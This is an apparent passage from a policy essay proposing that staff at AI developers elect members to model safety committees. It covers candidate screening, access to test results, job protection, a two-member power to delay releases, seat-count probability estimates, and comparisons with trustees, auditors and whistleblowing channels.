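Executives and anyone else who helps decide on releases should not be able to stand. Otherwise the seat could go to another manager, an outcome some interviewees in the TUC's pension research feared. Candidates might need the support of 20 colleagues and have to agree to complete training and follow the secrecy rules. A bad safety decision can be hard to reverse, so the case for screening candidates is stronger here than at most pension schemes. The company that runs the independent ballot should do the screening, using published conditions, which should not include whether a candidate would "fit".

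A secret ballot protects voters but not candidates. Two union supporters at DeepMind would talk to Steinhorn only anonymously, and their campaign took some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leaders. Their colleagues may want to elect people like this, but nobody can hold a committee seat anonymously. They are more likely to stand if they know beforehand what protection they will get. Managers should be able to remove only dangerous technical details or genuine secrets from what candidates write.

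The deadline for filling a vacancy should be short. Pension trustees should normally fill one within six months, but an AI developer could make several releases in that time while the seat is empty. The runner-up could take the seat at once and serve until a new election.

### Papers, time and protection

British Steel's worker directors became involved after the real decision had been made. To avoid this, elected members of a safety committee should see test results when executives do, including results from before and during training. They should also see the safety team's draft recommendation, any written disagreements and the incident log.

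The elected member needs to be able to talk to testers without a manager in the room, much as a union's safety representative can investigate a colleague's complaint. This matters because a company can delay information or bury the important part in a long document, even without meaning to. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this risk and recommends checking several sources against one another and getting to know a few trusted employees. Someone elected from the testing team already knows such employees.

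Serving on a safety committee takes time. The police technology company Axon had an outside ethics board that held only two official meetings a year, according to Schuett and colleagues. Two meetings would be too few for a company that may release several models in a year. FirstGroup's employee director seems to have spent most of his time on the role. At an AI developer, it might be sensible for a member to spend at least half the working week on the role, but not all of it, because a researcher who stops doing research soon loses touch with the field.

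The members should also have money for a lawyer and an outside technical expert, without having to ask executives for it each time. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about Facebook and Instagram posts, through a trust that it funds several years in advance. An American developer would need legal advice before copying this, because US law bans employers from supporting labour organisations.

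British law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for doing their job as a pension trustee or workplace safety representative. This probably would not cover a member of a model safety committee, so the protection would have to go into their contract. The company could agree not to dismiss, demote or relocate an elected member during their term or for a year afterwards without an independent person's consent. During that period, the member's shares would keep vesting and any visa sponsorship would continue. The committee could remove a member for proven misconduct, but never for how they voted.

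FirstGroup's experience supports giving elected members full access, under the same secrecy rules as other members. Unlike FirstGroup's employee director, they could be allowed to tell staff after a release how they voted and, in general terms, why, leaving out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor.

### The power to delay

Swedish safety representatives can halt dangerous work until an inspector arrives, a power that neither NHS governors nor British Steel's worker directors had. No official inspector has equivalent power over AI models, so somebody inside the company would have to settle any dispute over whether halted work is safe to resume.

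One workable rule would let any two elected members delay a release, a major training run or the internal use of a new model for two weeks. They could do this once per decision and would have to give written reasons. The full board would then consider the question and could overrule them, but would have to answer in writing. Two weeks is long enough to repeat a test or bring in an expert, and short enough that a mistaken delay should rarely ruin a company. Requiring two members stops one person from holding up every launch. The rule should not apply to urgent security fixes or to withdrawing a model, because delay could make either problem worse.

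As Schuett and colleagues point out, a committee that can meet only when the company asks it to is useless in an emergency. Any two elected members should therefore be able to call a meeting, just as two union safety representatives can require an employer to set up a safety committee. The rules should also say what happens if too few members attend. If a release needs the committee's approval, absences delay the launch, but if it goes ahead unless the committee objects, managers can prevent an objection by scheduling the meeting when members can't attend.

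### Three seats out of seven

On a safety committee of seven that decides by simple majority, four votes win. If the committee followed the one-third rule for pension trustees, staff would elect three members, who would need the vote of one of the four appointed members to win. A single elected member would need the votes of three of the six appointed members.

To see how much this matters, suppose the elected members all want to delay a release and each appointed member has a 20% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. With three elected members, the chance of a delay is the chance that at least one of the four appointed members agrees:

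$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

With one elected member it is only 10%, and with none it is 3%.

Suppose instead that the staff are reckless and their elected members all want to release the model, while each appointed member has a 60% chance of voting for delay. Three elected seats then cut the chance of a delay from 71% to 13%.

| Committee | Chance of delay if staff want it and appointed members mostly don't | Chance of delay if staff oppose it and appointed members mostly want it |
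|---|---|---|
| Seven appointed | 3% | 71% |
| Six appointed, one elected | 10% | 54% |
| Four appointed, three elected | 59% | 13% |
| Four appointed, three elected, with a double majority | 59% | 82% |

The last row adds a rule that a release needs four votes in total, including at least three from the appointed members. Staff can no longer get a model released with the help of one compliant director, but they can still help to stop a release. The extra rule therefore prevents most of the damage when staff are not careful and has no downside when they are.

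The assumption that appointed members vote independently is optimistic, because they read the same briefing and talk to the same executives. If the four appointed members always vote together, they can outvote three elected ones, and the chance of a delay is 20% however many seats staff have.

So what elected members tell the others may matter as much as how they vote. If one elected member produced evidence that raised each appointed member's chance of supporting a delay from 20% to 40%, the chance of the committee voting for a delay would rise from 10% to 46%. That is not far below the chance with three elected members who persuaded nobody.

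Three seats still seem better than one. The TUC wanted at least two worker directors on any board, and it takes two people to use the power to delay described above. Similarly, experts in Spain suggested that employees should have between a third and a half of board seats, depending on the company's size, according to Social Europe's *From Hitler’s Industrialists to Trump’s Tech Bros*. At a Delaware company, the three staff members would have to be directors, or the committee would have to sit below the board.

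### Five ways it could go wrong

**Shares.** A vote for delay could cost an elected member a lot, $200,000 in the earlier example. The company could remove this conflict by swapping the member's shares for cash at the start of the term, but few people would accept while AI companies' valuations are rising fast. Swapping them for a mix of shares in several AI companies might put off fewer candidates. The member would then lose much less from a delay that sent customers to a rival, but would still lose a lot from a disaster that hurt the whole industry.

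Under either solution, colleagues would still own shares and decide who wins the next election. A single term with no re-election would free members from pressure to protect the value of those shares, but it would also give them less reason to find out what colleagues think. At an AI developer, the financial pressure is probably a greater danger than losing touch with colleagues, so a single term looks like the better choice. British public bodies offer little evidence on this because their staff own no shares.

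Elected members could drift away from their colleagues and towards management, as British Steel's worker directors did. They should keep part of their old job, stay in their union if they have one, and meet regularly with the people who elected them. Executives should have no say in a member's pay or promotion during the term, because they could use rewards as well as threats to silence a critic.

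These rules could go too far and make managers guarded, as they were at the Post Office. A right to see papers early makes it harder for managers to settle everything before the meeting, but those determined to talk in private will still find ways to do so.

**Leaks.** A leaked safety paper could help an attacker, and a foreign intelligence service could easily identify the members from the election results. Both dangers also apply to appointed members, so the committee should keep a record of everyone who opens each document. An elected tester would often have already seen the material in their normal job. OpenAI's internal messages reached Lovely when staff had no elected seats. Staff who can raise an objection with a voting member may have less reason to take it to a journalist, but there is no good evidence either way.

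**Lack of expertise.** An AI researcher on a safety committee would often understand the model better than the outside directors, whereas the usual complaint about worker directors is that they cannot follow the accounts. The more likely problem is narrow expertise, since someone who knows how to detect deception in a model may know nothing about viruses. Training and paid advice help with this, as does reserving a seat for people who test models.

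A subtler risk is false confidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an oversight body to do it for them. An elected member should ask whether the testers have done their work properly, rather than try to redo it.

A company might give staff a seat on its safety committee and then ignore whoever holds it. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the UK Corporate Governance Code leaves companies free to make "hollow, tokenistic efforts", and cites a scholar who calls the Code's approach to employee representation a "non-starter". AI companies have disregarded their advisory bodies before. Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing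 it.

According to the law scholar Tallarita, cited in a Lawfare article, no internal body will survive unless the company's basic structure contains a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. The seats should therefore be in the charter or protected by a special share, and managers should not be able to change the committee's terms alone. The developer could also publish how often elected members delayed something and what happened next. If after two years the elected members have never seen a paper before executives made up their minds, they should resign and say why. A symbolic seat is worse than none, because the company can claim that its staff approved a release when they had no real chance to object.

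### Trustees, auditors and whistleblowers

Outside trustees handle the conflict of interest over shares better than staff do, because a company can choose trustees who own none, but they are still rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers' safety policies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board.

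The trustees' main weakness is that they depend on others to tell them what is going on. Elected staff would help most with this where overseers have little technical knowledge, so they would probably add more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

Elected staff could also tell the overseers how colleagues are likely to react. Time reported that, in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked frantically whether the upheaval at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and a company representative assured them that it couldn't. But the power to choose directors doesn't let a trust make a thousand researchers stay, so trustees who want to stop a popular launch will need somebody to explain their reasons to staff.

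Neither trustees nor staff speak for the public, which bears most of the risk. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to slow AI down. It would be representative of humanity and independent of developers and national governments. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a more modest council of experts and members of the public that could hold a board seat. Both proposals address who should decide how much risk is acceptable, which staff elections cannot settle. An assembly would still need insiders to tell it how large the risk is.

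Independent auditors are good at checking specific claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the results support its conclusions. They bring skills the company may lack and have no colleagues there to please. However, the company usually chooses and pays them, decides what they examine, and ends their involvement when the report is finished. An elected member could suggest where the auditor should look and then check, months later, that managers had fixed the faults. An auditor could tell the committee whether an elected member's fears were justified. If a developer could have only one of the two, an auditor with full access would be the safer choice for checking facts, while an elected member would be the safer choice for spotting problems nobody had thought to audit.

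Protected reporting helps people whom most colleagues disagree with, which an election cannot do. Elections reward popular views, and the one engineer who has noticed a dangerous flaw may be unpopular because they keep mentioning it. A confidential channel lets that engineer report the flaw without winning a vote or giving their name. However, the report may go to someone who has no power or no wish to act on it.

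Schuett and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An elected member is well placed to take this role because they can bring a whistleblower's report to the committee, ask for the test results and use their vote. But staff should keep other routes, including one to somebody outside the company, because the elected member may be a friend of the person the report is about.
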